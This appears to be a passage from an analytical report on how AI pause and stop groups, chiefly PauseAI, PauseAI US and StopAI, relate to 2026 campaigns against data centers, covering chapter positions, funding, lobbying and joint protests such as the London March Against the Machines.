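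Despite this caution, PauseAI still campaigns on some everyday grievances. In June 2026 its chapters were running a campaign called "AI is not just coming for your job", which used fear of unemployment to start conversations about catastrophe. The French chapter brought in six partner organizations and held demonstrations in three cities at once. PauseAI also helped organize a London march in February 2026 with groups focused on present-day harms.

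Da Rui and Fournes don't explain why they chose jobs over data centers. One likely reason is that job losses get worse as AI becomes more capable, so a worried worker already accepts part of the argument for a pause. A data center that dries up a family's well would do the same damage running last year's models, so the family's complaint doesn't lead as easily to that argument.

### What the chapters have said and may say

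Each chapter adopts a small set of shared documents on values, mission, public positions, messaging and conduct, and may add to them but not contradict them, according to da Rui and Fournes. PauseAI's *Core Positions* contains the ten statements that every chapter must adopt. They cover the power of AI, its speed and its dangers, and none mentions data centers. The eighth is that disinformation, bias and job displacement are real problems, but that addressing only today's harms is a "fundamental error". In its guide to setting up a national group, PauseAI also tells groups to modify the global strategy to fit local conditions.

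A chapter could therefore probably support a local moratorium, as long as it kept its focus on catastrophic risk and did not present the measure as a pause. If the global office objected, it could revoke the chapter's license to use the PauseAI name. In June it was also taking control of the web domains and social media channels that chapters use. There is no known case of the office disciplining a chapter over data centers.

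The clearest statement from any chapter comes from Australia. The same founding director wrote that when people bring up the construction and operation of data centers, the chapter tries "to stick to facts and always bring things back to x-risk", meaning the risk of extinction or something comparable. The chapter thus treats the subject as a distraction, though a useful one. This policy is only for conversations and doesn't commit the chapter to supporting or opposing any moratorium.

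PauseAI UK does not appear to have stated an explicit position on data center opposition. In its reply to Kendall, it shares her concern that five companies control 70% of the world's AI computing resources. But that objection is to who holds the power, and a moratorium on new data centers would leave those companies with what they already have. The British chapter may emphasize extinction less than the Australian chapter. A commenter who attended the London march complained that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned it.

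PauseAI's silence is most notable in France, where campaigners called for a data center moratorium before the American wave began. La Quadrature du Net's *« Simplification » Bill* (2025) describes a bill that would let the national government impose huge data centers on local areas, with more exemptions from planning and environmental rules. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group, and its partners in the Hiatus coalition responded in March 2025 by calling for a two-year moratorium. PauseAI's French chapter, Pause IA, has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and it collected AI safety pledges from candidates in the 2026 municipal elections, but no statement from it on the moratorium can be found.

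The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag and collected 152 professors' signatures for a statement on red lines, or limits that AI must never cross. It does not appear to have published a position on data centers either. These chapters' silence is not good evidence of their views, because most chapters are small and run by volunteers, and they may have been busy with other work.

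PauseAI may find it harder to stay silent on data centers in Europe, where most of its chapters are. On November 6 and 7, 2026, campaigners in several European countries held days of action under the name Stop Dirty Data Centres, calling for a freeze on new large data centers (Euronews, *Protests across Europe to call for freeze on new large data centres*, 2026). PauseAI's global office does not appear to have commented on that demand.

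### The attacks of spring 2026

On April 10, 2026, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man, and OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he faces an attempted murder charge. That spring, somebody also fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilor who had supported a $500 million data center, and left a "no data centers" note under the doormat.

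*Anti-Data-Center Revolt Gains Traction*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, presents both attacks as examples of hostility to data centers. Its evidence for the first suggests a different motive. According to a federal affidavit, the suspect had written about the risk that AI poses to humanity, which is PauseAI's own subject. The article therefore supports da Rui and Fournes's fear that outsiders will confuse the two movements, although here the data center opponents have more reason to complain.

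PauseAI had to respond because the suspect had used its public server on Discord, a chat platform. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) condemns the attack and all violence, intimidation and harassment. It says that the man joined the server about two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Moderators had flagged one as ambiguous and warned him. He held no role, attended no events and took part in no campaigns. PauseAI banned him after the attack. It also discloses that a moderator began deleting his messages, as was usual after a ban, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them.

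Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that both groups denied the suspect in the attack had ever been a member. But Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, calls him "a 20-year-old PauseAI member" in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail* and treats the attack as the predictable result of an ideology.

These events give some support for keeping a distance from data center campaigns, because they confirm that even a thin connection to violence is a real danger to PauseAI. But distance would not have prevented the April episode, which ran through PauseAI's own chat server and involved no ally. Two attacks are also weak evidence of which movement is more prone to violence. Hundreds of data center groups were active that spring, and the note in Indianapolis does not tie the shooting to any of them.

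An alliance would still increase the number of people whose behavior could hurt PauseAI. PauseAI asks people at its protests to commit to a code of conduct that rules out physical and verbal aggression, but it could not impose one on a crowd someone else gathered. Da Rui and Fournes also count "illegal factions" as part of this danger, which would presumably include the Dutch trespassers, even though they were peaceful.

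However, PauseAI argues in its statement that frightened people look for ways to act, and that without organized, peaceful movements some of them will act alone, with nobody urging restraint. If that is right, it applies to angry residents too, and a group experienced in nonviolent protest might do more good by working among them than by keeping its distance.

### Claims of foreign influence

Da Rui and Fournes mention the accusation that data center opponents are foreign plants, but they don't say who makes it or on what evidence. Brookings describes a more specific claim, that Chinese influence operations and propaganda explain the opposition, and responds that this overlooks genuine public concern about electricity rates, water and the environment. Public evidence that a foreign government started or funds the local groups is hard to find.

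Brookings' reply does not rule out foreign meddling. A government could easily run fake accounts that cheer on a movement it did not create, but producing turnout and ballot wins would be much harder. Waging Nonviolence (2026) reports that about 1,100 people came to the fairgrounds in Box Elder County, Utah, when the commissioners voted on the project there, and opponents won nearly all of November's local ballot measures. It is implausible that foreign accounts caused much of this.

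For PauseAI, whether the claim is true may matter less than how opponents could use it. PauseAI is an easy target for the same accusation because it is an international organization with Dutch origins that wants to halt an industry led by American companies. One commenter under the June post was already asking whether foreign money was propping up a movement against American AI. Allying with data center groups would give people who believe the claim about those groups a reason to believe it about PauseAI too. But that risk is as much a reason to publish accounts and name donors as it is to avoid allies.

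### What PauseAI gives up by staying away

PauseAI's largest protest, in London, drew about 300 people, while a county vote on a data center in rural Utah drew more than three times as many. The commissioners approved the project over the residents' opposition, but the county then adopted a six-month moratorium on further data centers. After the November elections, even Donald Trump Jr. said that investors had underestimated the backlash against AI (Stan, 2026, *Trump Jr says investors underestimated the AI backlash*). By Tilly's test, data center opponents have the numbers and the commitment that PauseAI is trying to build from almost nothing.

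Much of the theory in the June post supports working with data center groups. Da Rui and Fournes expect movements that defend their members' own interests to grow faster than movements on behalf of others, such as future generations. They cite sociologist Doug McAdam's 1986 study of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went differed from those who didn't mainly in their ties to other participants and their organizing experience. Data center groups consist of neighbors with an immediate interest and, by now, a good deal of organizing experience.

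Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* also argues that protests against future superintelligence, with carefully hedged demands, can attract only a limited number of people, and that the movement needs a broad coalition to turn public anger into political action. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that almost no major AI safety organization has tried coalition-building or activism, and that PauseAI was for a long time the only exception its author knew of. But Transformer also observes that plenty of people with no interest in AI safety "love Gen Z dudes who attack CEOs". Anyone who tries to channel public anger will therefore encounter the people da Rui and Fournes are worried about.

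PauseAI answers that numbers alone do not make a constituency. In the comments, it contrasts its plans with Occupy Wall Street, whose participants shared a grievance but had no clear demand. That criticism is fair when applied to general anti-AI feeling, but it does not fit data center campaigns, which have a very clear demand and often win it. Their demand differs from PauseAI's, however, which is a problem for PauseAI because residents joined to stop a building and many may stop campaigning once they succeed.

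PauseAI has options between a full alliance and none. It could treat data centers as it already treats jobs, by turning up where people are worried and making its own case, without asking anyone to halt construction. The Australian chapter does this on a small scale whenever somebody raises the subject. Endorsing the Moratorium Act outright would be much riskier, because PauseAI insists on an international treaty.

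### Whether PauseAI's money ran out

The June post was also an appeal for funds. PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, partly funded by a Future of Life Institute grant. It announced the grant while hiring for four paid positions. Its money was due to run out in October 2026. Da Rui and Fournes estimated that keeping the executive team and two conferences a year would cost $300,000, and that growing as planned would cost about $1 million.

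Replying to a comment on the post, PauseAI said it had just heard of a donation that would fund it for roughly two more months, until about December. If that money also ran out, it said, it would go back to being run by volunteers. No later announcement of new funding, layoffs or closure can be found, so it is unclear what happened.

The safeguards against drift depend on this money because they need staff to train organizers, approve materials and decide when a chapter has gone too far. Without paid central staff, chapters would be freer to make their own decisions about data centers but would have less help making them. At least one chapter would carry on, since PauseAI Australia says it does not rely on the global organization's funding.

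## PauseAI US and StopAI

Neither PauseAI US nor StopAI is known to have endorsed or rejected the Moratorium Act, or to have taken a position on data center campaigns in general. PauseAI's reasons for caution can't be attributed to them, because PauseAI US is a separate organization and StopAI's founders split from PauseAI over tactics. Most of the evidence about both groups dates from before the summer of 2026, and either could have commented since in a newsletter or on social media. Still, their demands and choice of targets give some idea of how well a data center campaign would fit their work.

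### A treaty first, safeguards in the meantime

In an undated call for volunteers, PauseAI US asks for a global treaty on smarter-than-human AI and for federal and state initiatives to put safeguards on frontier AI. In its profile on the volunteering site Idealist, also undated, the group calls more specifically for regulation of the chips that train and run the most powerful AI, and for a pause on training runs above a threshold of computing power. People could keep using systems below that threshold.

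So PauseAI US is willing to restrict hardware, but it doesn't object to data centers themselves. It would accept one that ran only permitted models. A data center moratorium like New York's is a state initiative, but it doesn't put safeguards on frontier AI.

PauseAI US might still value a moratorium bill for its effect on public debate. On an undated fundraising page, the group predicts that most of its positive impact will come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies people consider acceptable. Demanding a treaty could make milder safety measures easier to pass, even if governments never sign one. A bill to halt data center construction could be useful in the same way, even if it never became law. One forecaster gave the Moratorium Act a "less than zero" chance, according to Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* (2026).

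But a long debate about water and electricity could get the public used to the idea of halting data center construction without making a ban on superhuman AI seem any less strange.

### What volunteers asked Congress for in April 2026

The best evidence of the group's priorities comes from PauseCon, a conference it held in Washington from April 11 to 14, 2026. PauseAI US's *PauseCon US* advertised it as the group's first nationwide conference on grassroots lobbying, in which ordinary constituents, not paid lobbyists, make the case to their own representatives' offices. Felix De Simone, the organizing director, scheduled meetings for at least sixty people. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, by an attendee from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a nonprofit that warns of extinction from superhuman AI), describes what the volunteers asked for:

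- support for a global treaty that would halt frontier AI development
- a public statement from the member of Congress about the risk of extinction
- as a more moderate option, support for the AI Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025

Volunteers led with the treaty and the statement. They also asked members of the foreign policy committees for a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees for a hearing on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They asked Senate Commerce Committee members to push for a floor vote on the Evaluation Act, which had been stuck in the committee for some time.

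These requests do not include the Moratorium Act, which Sanders had introduced 17 days before the conference opened and which went to the same Senate committee. If PauseAI US had strongly supported the Act, it would probably have told its volunteers to bring it up, so the omission is modest evidence that it did not.

The Act's absence from the briefing binders is much weaker evidence of refusal. A group that disliked the Act would have left it out, but so would a group that hadn't yet read it closely or whose leaders disagreed about it. Seventeen days is not long for a small organization to settle on a position and rewrite its binders. The attendee also mentions that PauseAI US has a limited lobbying budget and thought the Evaluation Act was good enough to spend some of that budget on officially endorsing it. People at the conference were divided even on that bill, with some calling it solid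 transparency regulation and others seeing it as mainly a way to send a message.

The volunteers' case for a treaty would also have been awkward to combine with the Act. They argued that China doesn't want to lose control of AI either, that bitter enemies cooperated during the Cold War, and that inspectors could verify a deal. Connor Leahy, an AI entrepreneur who spoke as a guest, recalled a congressional staffer asking whether he was one of the "idiots who want China to win". He had answered that a unilateral pause would obviously be dumb and that the United States should negotiate an international deal. A volunteer who gave that answer would have had to explain why the office should also sponsor an American halt on construction.

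Party politics may be another obstacle. PauseAI US describes itself as a coalition of Americans of all political affiliations, and the bill it endorsed has a sponsor from each party. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez are both well to the left. When the House version came out in June, Ocasio-Cortez's office began its case for it with the immigration agency ICE using AI to surveil Americans, and with sexually explicit deepfakes. A Republican staffer open to hearing about extinction might stop listening at that point.

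However, the parties may be closer on this than the list of sponsors suggests. Asked about the moratorium proposal, Hawley replied, "What they're getting at there is the real concern people have," Understanding AI reports. He did not endorse the bill, but PauseAI US could probably support it without alienating him.

Close to 100 people rallied in front of the Capitol between meetings on April 13. In a speech there, which he later published as *A future worth fighting for*, De Simone compared AI companies to a space agency that launched people on rockets it could not steer. He asked political leaders to negotiate a ban on superintelligent AI with China and did not mention data centers. The speech was short and the rally was for a treaty, so little can be inferred from the omission.

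### Holly Elmore and the "avalanche of outrage"

PauseAI US seems more comfortable than the international federation with people who dislike AI for other reasons. One speaker at PauseCon described an "avalanche of outrage" about AI that nobody fully controls but that activists can partly direct. A local organizer told the conference that passersby at a petition table would notice "AI" on the banner and ask whether the group was for or against it. When the organizer answered "anti-AI" or "pro-human", many signed on the spot.

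PauseAI US founder Holly Elmore called for "moralizing, confrontational advocacy" in her talk. The attendee noticed some tension between this and the lobbying workshop, which taught polite conversation with officials.

Data center opponents are an obvious part of the avalanche and probably the best organized. But the attendee does not report that Elmore or anyone else at PauseCon mentioned them. Channeling people's anger into support for a treaty also does not require adopting their demands. A resident fighting a data center can sign a PauseAI US petition without the group supporting her campaign.

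Elmore's other public appearances don't settle whether PauseAI US supports the Moratorium Act. Transformer reports that she spoke at Stop the AI Race, a protest in San Francisco on March 21, 2026. The protest's head organizer, Michaël Trazzi, and others there said happily that "we have Bernie on our side", but Sanders did not announce the bill until four days later, and Trazzi was not speaking for PauseAI US. Elmore also gave a long interview for Foom Magazine's *The moral critic of the AI industry* in November and December 2025, before there was a bill.

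PauseAI US also tells its volunteers to state their true concerns frankly, which could make some data center hearings difficult for them. In September 2025, hundreds of people came to a planning commission meeting in Howell Township, Michigan (population about 8,000), to oppose a billion-dollar project. More than a hundred people spoke, which is more than attended the Capitol rally, and almost two-thirds of the speakers mentioned water. Understanding AI argues that data centers use little water compared with factories, farms or leisure, and reports that some AI safety advocates agree. A volunteer who shares that view could not honestly repeat the argument about water.

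She could talk about extinction instead, but a planning commission decides how people may use land and has no obvious way to act on that risk. Electricity would be easier common ground, since data centers use a lot of it and utilities sometimes pass the cost of upgrades to all their customers.

The same rule may help explain why PauseAI US did not sign the June letter to Congress that Food & Water Watch organized. The letter calls the rapid growth of data centers "one of the biggest environmental and social threats of our generation" and puts energy, pollution and water first. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone could honestly sign it, but it would be an odd way to state their main concern.

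### What the local groups do

PauseAI US had about 30 local groups in April 2026 and hoped to have about 75 by the end of the year. Volunteers run the groups, working five to ten hours a week. Organizers came to PauseCon from as far away as Boise and Anchorage. In one attendee's account of the event, an organizer described talking to people in line at a music festival, and another had followed up with his representative's office for weeks until it came around. None of the activities in the account involved a zoning dispute or a data center.

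PauseAI DC, the Washington group, organized the rally at the Capitol. Its *PauseAI Capitol Day of Action* promised a "peaceful, lawful, and respectful" event with a police permit. The group's undated notice, *DC March for an AI Treaty*, announces a march from the Capitol to the State Department to demand that diplomats begin negotiating. The marchers would have a permit and would not block traffic.

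This strict approach to the law still allows PauseAI US to join data center campaigns. Testifying at a public hearing is legal, and the group already trains people to speak to officials. It has also advertised for local leaders in places where the issue is prominent, including Columbus and Dayton in Ohio, the state with the most local ballot measures on data centers in November 2026. The overlap is probably a coincidence, since any national organization would want to reach cities this big.

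There is no known case of a local group testifying against a data center or endorsing a local moratorium. At the local level, this is especially weak evidence that none has done so. A volunteer might speak at a county meeting and be recorded only in the minutes, and others may attend as private residents.

The national newsletter has focused on other topics. Reletter's *PauseAI US* lists the headings of four issues from August 2025 to February 2026. Two are about preemption, meaning federal action to override state AI laws, and one of these calls its defeat a "grassroots victory". No heading mentions data centers, but a heading covers only part of an issue, and all four issues came out before the Moratorium Act. In opposing preemption, PauseAI US shares a goal with data center opponents, who also want states to be free to act when Congress does not.

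PauseAI US hoped to act as a plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies. On a donation page from 2025 or earlier, it also says that it belongs to the Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, named after a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy. An alliance with data center groups would be a bigger step, since that coalition already shared PauseAI US's goal of international control. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between communities protesting a data center and researchers who write about the far future of AI. It reports a suggestion that the groups meet regularly to look for a common aim, though many people doubt this would work.

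### StopAI's permanent ban

StopAI says in an undated proposal that a permanent ban on smarter-than-human AI would prevent "human extinction, mass job loss, and many other problems". Another undated StopAI statement calls for shutting down every project working toward such AI, beginning with OpenAI. A 2025 protest notice, quoted in *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI*, directs the same demands at the American government. In February 2026, UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* described the aim as a permanent and binding international ban.

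StopAI's ban would be permanent, which may affect how the group sees data centers. PauseAI US expects people to build more powerful systems once they know how to do so safely, which will require large computers. Under StopAI's ban, the largest training campuses would lose much of their purpose, so StopAI has less reason than PauseAI US to regret a canceled one. StopAI's main demand does not cover weaker AI, which would still need data centers.

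StopAI practices civil disobedience, breaking the law openly and without violence to force a response. According to PauseAI, quoted in Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* (2025), StopAI exists because PauseAI's leaders would not let StopAI's future founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, take illegal direct action.

In February 2025, police arrested Reichstadter and two other protesters for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. In September, he and two others went on hunger strike outside AI companies. Futurism reports that during his protest at Anthropic that year, he called on its managers, directors and employees to "immediately stop their reckless actions". In October, someone from the San Francisco public defender's office served Sam Altman on stage with a subpoena to appear at the StopAI protesters' trial.

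In November 2025, StopAI announced that a senior member had allegedly renounced nonviolence and assaulted a colleague who had stopped him from trying to buy weapons. The group denounced him and warned the authorities and AI companies. It was still publicly committed to nonviolence three months later, when UnHerd quoted its website as saying, "Non-violent resistance is the only answer."

PauseAI US responded to the crisis by saying that it "does not work with StopAI and has not since StopAI was founded". If it keeps to that policy, a data center coalition that welcomes StopAI might have more trouble recruiting PauseAI US.

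### Whether disruption makes data centers a better target

StopAI's willingness to break the law gives it no extra reason to protest lawfully against data centers. Anyone can speak at a hearing or collect signatures, and PauseAI US is at least as well prepared to do so as StopAI. Civil disobedience would be a poor fit for most local campaigns because they depend on persuading council members and voters. Local news coverage of opponents being arrested would help the developer, particularly after the shooting at an Indianapolis councilor's home in spring 2026.

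StopAI does have other reasons to take an interest in data center opposition. It already campaigns against job losses, which the June letter to Congress also mentions. It also thinks nonviolent movements can win quickly "when a large enough group of people cooperate towards a common goal", according to its website, as quoted by UnHerd. StopAI is far from having a group that large. In 2025 it was inviting people to a weekly meeting at a San Francisco sports bar, while data center opponents were filling township halls.

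StopAI's politics might also help it with residents. One of its best-known supporters, Émile Torres, is a prominent critic of the AI safety movement, and the group has heckled and criticized several of that movement's leading figures. Residents who see AI safety as a project of the technology industry might trust StopAI more for this, but they might also be put off by how it treats people who agree with it about the danger of AI.

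StopAI has no known public position on data center opposition, but its choice of protest sites offers some evidence. Every action in Transformer's guide took place at a company's offices or at an event with a speaker from the AI world. That fits a strategy of confronting the people who decide whether to build dangerous AI, since an engineer can refuse to train the next model while a data center contractor has no say in what the computers will do. However, the offices are also close to where StopAI's members live, which may explain the choice, and the guide covers the group only up to November 2025.

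That was four months before Sanders announced the Moratorium Act. The Act is temporary and does not ban any AI, so StopAI could reasonably see it as either a first step or a distraction. The superintelligence ban that Sanders and Casar unveiled in September 2026 is much closer to StopAI's demand, and StopAI could support that bill without taking a position on data centers.

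## Joint marches and groups that campaign on both issues

Some campaigners treat data centers and the dangers of AI as a single cause. They mostly argue that a few companies are changing people's towns, jobs and future without their consent. Humans First, a conservative American group that coordinated nationwide protests in July 2026, says in *Big Tech is building in your backyard. You weren't asked* that companies impose data centers through secret deals and shell companies. In Britain, a spokesperson for Pull the Plug, a new group worried about AI in daily life, said of AI itself that "we didn't get any say in it".

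People can agree with this argument whether or not they have ever thought about superintelligence. But companies and governments could answer it by asking for people's consent. If a town voted for a data center, that would settle the question of consent without making the model trained there any safer.

### The London march of February 28, 2026

PauseAI's British chapter and Pull the Plug organized the March Against the Machines with several smaller groups. One of them, Assemble, campaigns for citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts and decide on a policy. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Pull the Plug was only a few months old. Its founders are Harry Atkinson, a former story editor in the film industry, and Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion.

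The marchers set off from OpenAI's office on Pentonville Road and walked around King's Cross to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, stopping for speeches. They finished at a church in Bloomsbury, where the organizers served hot food and held an assembly.

Turnout seems to have been about 300. PauseAI (2026) reported more than 300, Transformer estimated 300 at the peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day, including the assembly. Evans (2026), in a hostile account titled *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, saw about 100 people at the opening rally. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer wrote of "thousands", which no other account supports.

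The coalition march was several times larger than PauseAI's London protest the previous summer, which had drawn a few dozen people. PauseAI's British chapter says the two main groups were equally represented at the march, but one participant who looked at the online sign-ups guessed that Pull the Plug's supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one. That would mean PauseAI brought about 75 people.

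Each organizer had its own demand:

- PauseAI wanted the chief executive of every AI company to publicly support a pause in principle. This meant a promise to pause if every other developer did so at the same time and independent auditors checked. It counted Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as having already agreed.
- Pull the Plug, in *March Against The Machines*, called on the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions.

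Neither demand mentions data centers. The two demands are compatible, but PauseAI was marching beside a group whose proposed assembly could reject a pause, decide that Britain should build AI faster, or approve many new data centers.

Transformer found that marchers nonetheless often cited data centers, and their water use, as a concern. Real Media reports that Tom Stoneham, a philosophy professor at the University of York, spoke about requests to connect 140 new data centers to the British grid. Together the data centers could need 50 gigawatts, more than the country's peak demand of 45 gigawatts in February, though developers will probably not build all of them. According to Evans, the crowd booed when a speaker on energy predicted more fossil fuels and more nuclear power.

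In Extinction Rebellion UK's *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (2026), the volunteer mentioned earlier describes a passerby asking what she feared most about AI. She thought first of warfare and surveillance, but found them hard to explain to a stranger in the street, so she started with the energy and water that data centers use. The passerby, a lawyer, was worried about his own job.

### How the march came to count as a data center protest

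On the same weekend, the environmental charity Global Action Plan coordinated two days of protests across Britain against data centers. Campaigners gathered outside the energy ministry, residents of Iver in Buckinghamshire held a flash mob, and people in North Ockenden, on the edge of London, protested against a 600-megawatt project. Global Action Plan wants a moratorium on new AI data centers until the government decides how many the country needs and the industry reports its power and water use.

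Reuters' *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* (2026) previewed the March Against the Machines as one of the biggest of these protests. Global Action Plan's *Campaigners unite to stop dirty Data Centres* (2026) includes the march in its account of the weekend and reports the call for citizens' assemblies, but leaves out the pause. PauseAI's press release explains the pause at length but doesn't mention data centers.

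PauseAI helped organize a march that others counted as a data center protest, but this doesn't make it a co-organizer of the campaign against data centers. A co-organizer helps choose the demands and speakers, and can fairly be held responsible for them. Global Action Plan names 12 organizations and local groups that supported the days of action, including Pull the Plug but not PauseAI. The march's organizers did cite Global Action Plan's support, so PauseAI presumably knew of the connection and accepted it.

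Photographs of the march are even weaker evidence of an alliance. Organizers handed out placards in PauseAI's orange and black that anybody could carry, and one marcher estimated that these made up about half of all the placards. News outlets later used pictures of them to illustrate stories about public worry over AI in general. PauseAI was pleased because readers saw the word "pause" next to a broad concern, but the pictures don't show what the people holding the placards think of data centers.

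### The closing assembly and what the partners left unsaid

Da Rui and Fournes later wrote that people who had joined the march because of AI's current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the assembly. If they did, that would be a good reason to march with people who have other complaints.

A marcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone described the same assembly differently. Participants discussed their worries and what to do about them in small groups. In this marcher's group, three people were mainly worried about extinction and three about other things. Another group reported that its members could all agree that people should be able to hide the AI buttons in apps such as WhatsApp. The final summary put extinction first in a long list of concerns. The marcher reported no general agreement on a pause, but admitted to having mostly stopped listening partway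 through.

PauseAI claimed in a fundraising appeal that participants "converged" on a pause, but there is no published record of a vote. Some participants probably became more open to a pause, but "converged" looks too strong. They had just spent an afternoon marching with PauseAI, so they were not a representative sample of people worried about current harms.

The organizers kept the coalition together with a vaguer message. Outside Google DeepMind, Fournes told the crowd that people concerned about safety, ethics, labor, democracy, art and human dignity had all reached the same conclusion: "slow down". His list did not include the environment. "Slow down" covers much more than a pause on the most powerful systems. Some marchers told Transformer they doubted that most people need AI at all, and one musician wanted a license for each legitimate use.

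Transformer reported that PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, the group's main concern. One commenter's complaint that PauseAI's speaker never mentioned extinction therefore cannot be true of every PauseAI speaker. Evans describes marchers enthusiastically joining a chant that everyone will die if companies build "Big AI".

Even so, the mixture put off some people on both sides. The marcher who feared extinction thought that general left-wing hostility to big technology companies had drowned out the sensible speeches, and would probably skip another march if PauseAI organized it with a group they disliked. In *Pull the Plug/Pause AI Protest in London Thoughts*, sayyesdono complained instead that the speakers' "doomer" talk advertised AI as more powerful than it is.

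PauseAI got its largest protest, as well as coverage from the BBC and *MIT Technology Review*. Pull the Plug got a partner with an established British chapter, and it had to leave out less of its own message because it already lists AI going rogue among its worries, along with jobs and teenagers' use of chatbots.

### Humans First, from safety project to "America First"

Humans First is harder to classify because an AI safety organization helped create it and conservative activists now run it. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* traces the idea for the group to Joe Allen, a writer and former editor on Steve Bannon's show *War Room*. Allen says he began discussing it in the summer of 2025 with Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang, who run the Center for AI Safety. In January 2026 Zhang and a colleague incorporated the organization that became Humans First.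 The Center incubated it and lent it money.

The group started out nonpartisan, with a left-wing coalition under Alexander McCoy and a right-wing one under Amy Kremer. Kremer was an early leader of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009, and she helped organize the rally that preceded the January 6, 2021 attack on the Capitol. The leader of the Alliance for Secure AI, also a former Tea Party organizer, had recommended her. Reuters calls her a co-founder, but Transformer reports that others had already started the project when she joined.

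In April 2026 Humans First became a purely conservative group, with Kremer as chair and an "America First AI policy" as its aim. She told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that left and right work too differently to share an organization. Allen, who had wanted a nonpartisan movement, left over the split.

Critics call Humans First astroturf, meaning a campaign that rich donors present as grassroots. They point out that the Center for AI Safety received more than $10.5 million between late 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz backs the grantmaker, which is also Transformer's main funder. Kremer says Humans First has taken no money from Moskovitz. She told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid its loan from the Center, but she would not say how much it was. It is unclear whether Humans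 First has other large funders.

The loan and the incubation show that a safety organization helped start Humans First, but not that anyone manufactured the anger about data centers, which was widespread before the group existed. Humans First turned to data centers after it had separated from the Center for AI Safety, so its statements about them do not commit the center.

### Two moderate demands

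Humans First asks for less than many people at its protests do. It describes itself as "pro-innovation" and says it does not support a national data center moratorium. Reuters' *Data Center Opponents Stage 142 Protests Across 42 States* (2026) reports that Kremer and some local organizers also reject moratoriums like New York's. The organizers demanded open decision-making, protection of natural resources and health, benefits such as well-paid union jobs, and a way to hold developers to their promises.

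Humans First wants the government to review the most powerful AI models before companies release them. In May 2026, it organized a letter asking President Trump to make these reviews mandatory, and more than 60 of his allies signed, including Bannon, according to the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models*. Like the Moratorium Act's first condition for lifting its halt, the reviews would cover the release of models but not their training. Humans First wants to regulate data centers and AI models rather than stop either.

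When Kremer announced the July protests, she objected both to the spread of data centers and to "the dangerous AI systems being built within them", according to Axios' *Conservatives plan nationwide protest against AI data centers*. But the protest website's list of dangers consisted of secrecy, water use, air pollution, national security, energy, land use and noise, and did not include losing control of AI.

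### The protests of July 18, 2026

Humans First had 13 protest locations in June. On the eve of the protests it had at least 125, and Reuters reported 142 protests in 42 states afterwards. Texas had the most, with 18. Humans First set a date and invited local groups to sign up, rather than organizing most of the protests from scratch.

Nobody published a national turnout, and Reuters heard from organizers that attendance was lower than expected in some rural areas and in cities such as Atlanta. The known counts are small:

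| Location | Approximate attendance |
|---|---|
| Atlanta, Georgia | 12 |
| Tyler, Texas | 12 |
| Kenilworth, New Jersey | more than 30 |
| Imperial County, California | 50 |

These average about 26 people. If they were typical, which is far from certain, the day drew fewer than 4,000. *On the Ground at the "National" Day of Protests Against Data Centers*, by Steidler, a critic of the event, notes that there was no protest in Loudoun County, Virginia, which has the country's highest concentration of data centers. The July 18 protests showed that opposition was widespread, but the crowds at council meetings are better evidence of how strongly people feel.

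In Kenilworth, residents had been fighting a data center planned by CoreWeave before they joined the national event. Renee Spaziani, who helped organize the protest, learned only that day that Kremer had worked on the January 6 rally. Some progressives had emailed Spaziani beforehand, worried about what else Humans First stood for. The protesters Transformer interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. They wanted data center development to stop, which is more than the group asks for.

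The arrangement worked because neither side brought up the disagreement. The residents got a national story and reporters at their protest, while Humans First could present itself as the voice of a movement that mostly wants something stronger. Efforts to raise concern about AI risk benefited least. In Reuters' reporting, that concern is clearest in the comments of Eva Cardona, the organizer in Tyler, who said that unregulated AI alarmed her and that she wanted to do more than post on Facebook.

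### Other campaigns that combine the issues

Humans in Control, which is separate from Humans First, is closer to PauseAI's position. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026, and Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over in August. Its volunteers talk about data centers, jobs, child safety and scams, as well as the possibility that people lose control of AI. Its long-term goal is a verifiable international agreement not to develop superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it.

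Humans in Control's announcement makes no demand about data centers. Data centers are one of the worries its volunteers can use to start a conversation, much as PauseAI uses jobs. The group planned a national day of action for November 14, 2026, with presentations on AI risks in towns and cities, not protests at building sites. It hopes to influence the president who takes office in 2029, which is a slower schedule than most pause advocates would like.

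Washington AI Resistance's *MORATORIUM NOW* combines both issues in one demand. It called a day of action across Washington State on October 4 for a moratorium and "real regulation of data centers and AI that puts people first". Supporters of an AI pause could take part under that wording, but the demand does not include a pause.

### Which pause and stop groups took part

The London march is the only one of these events that a pause or stop group is known to have helped organize.

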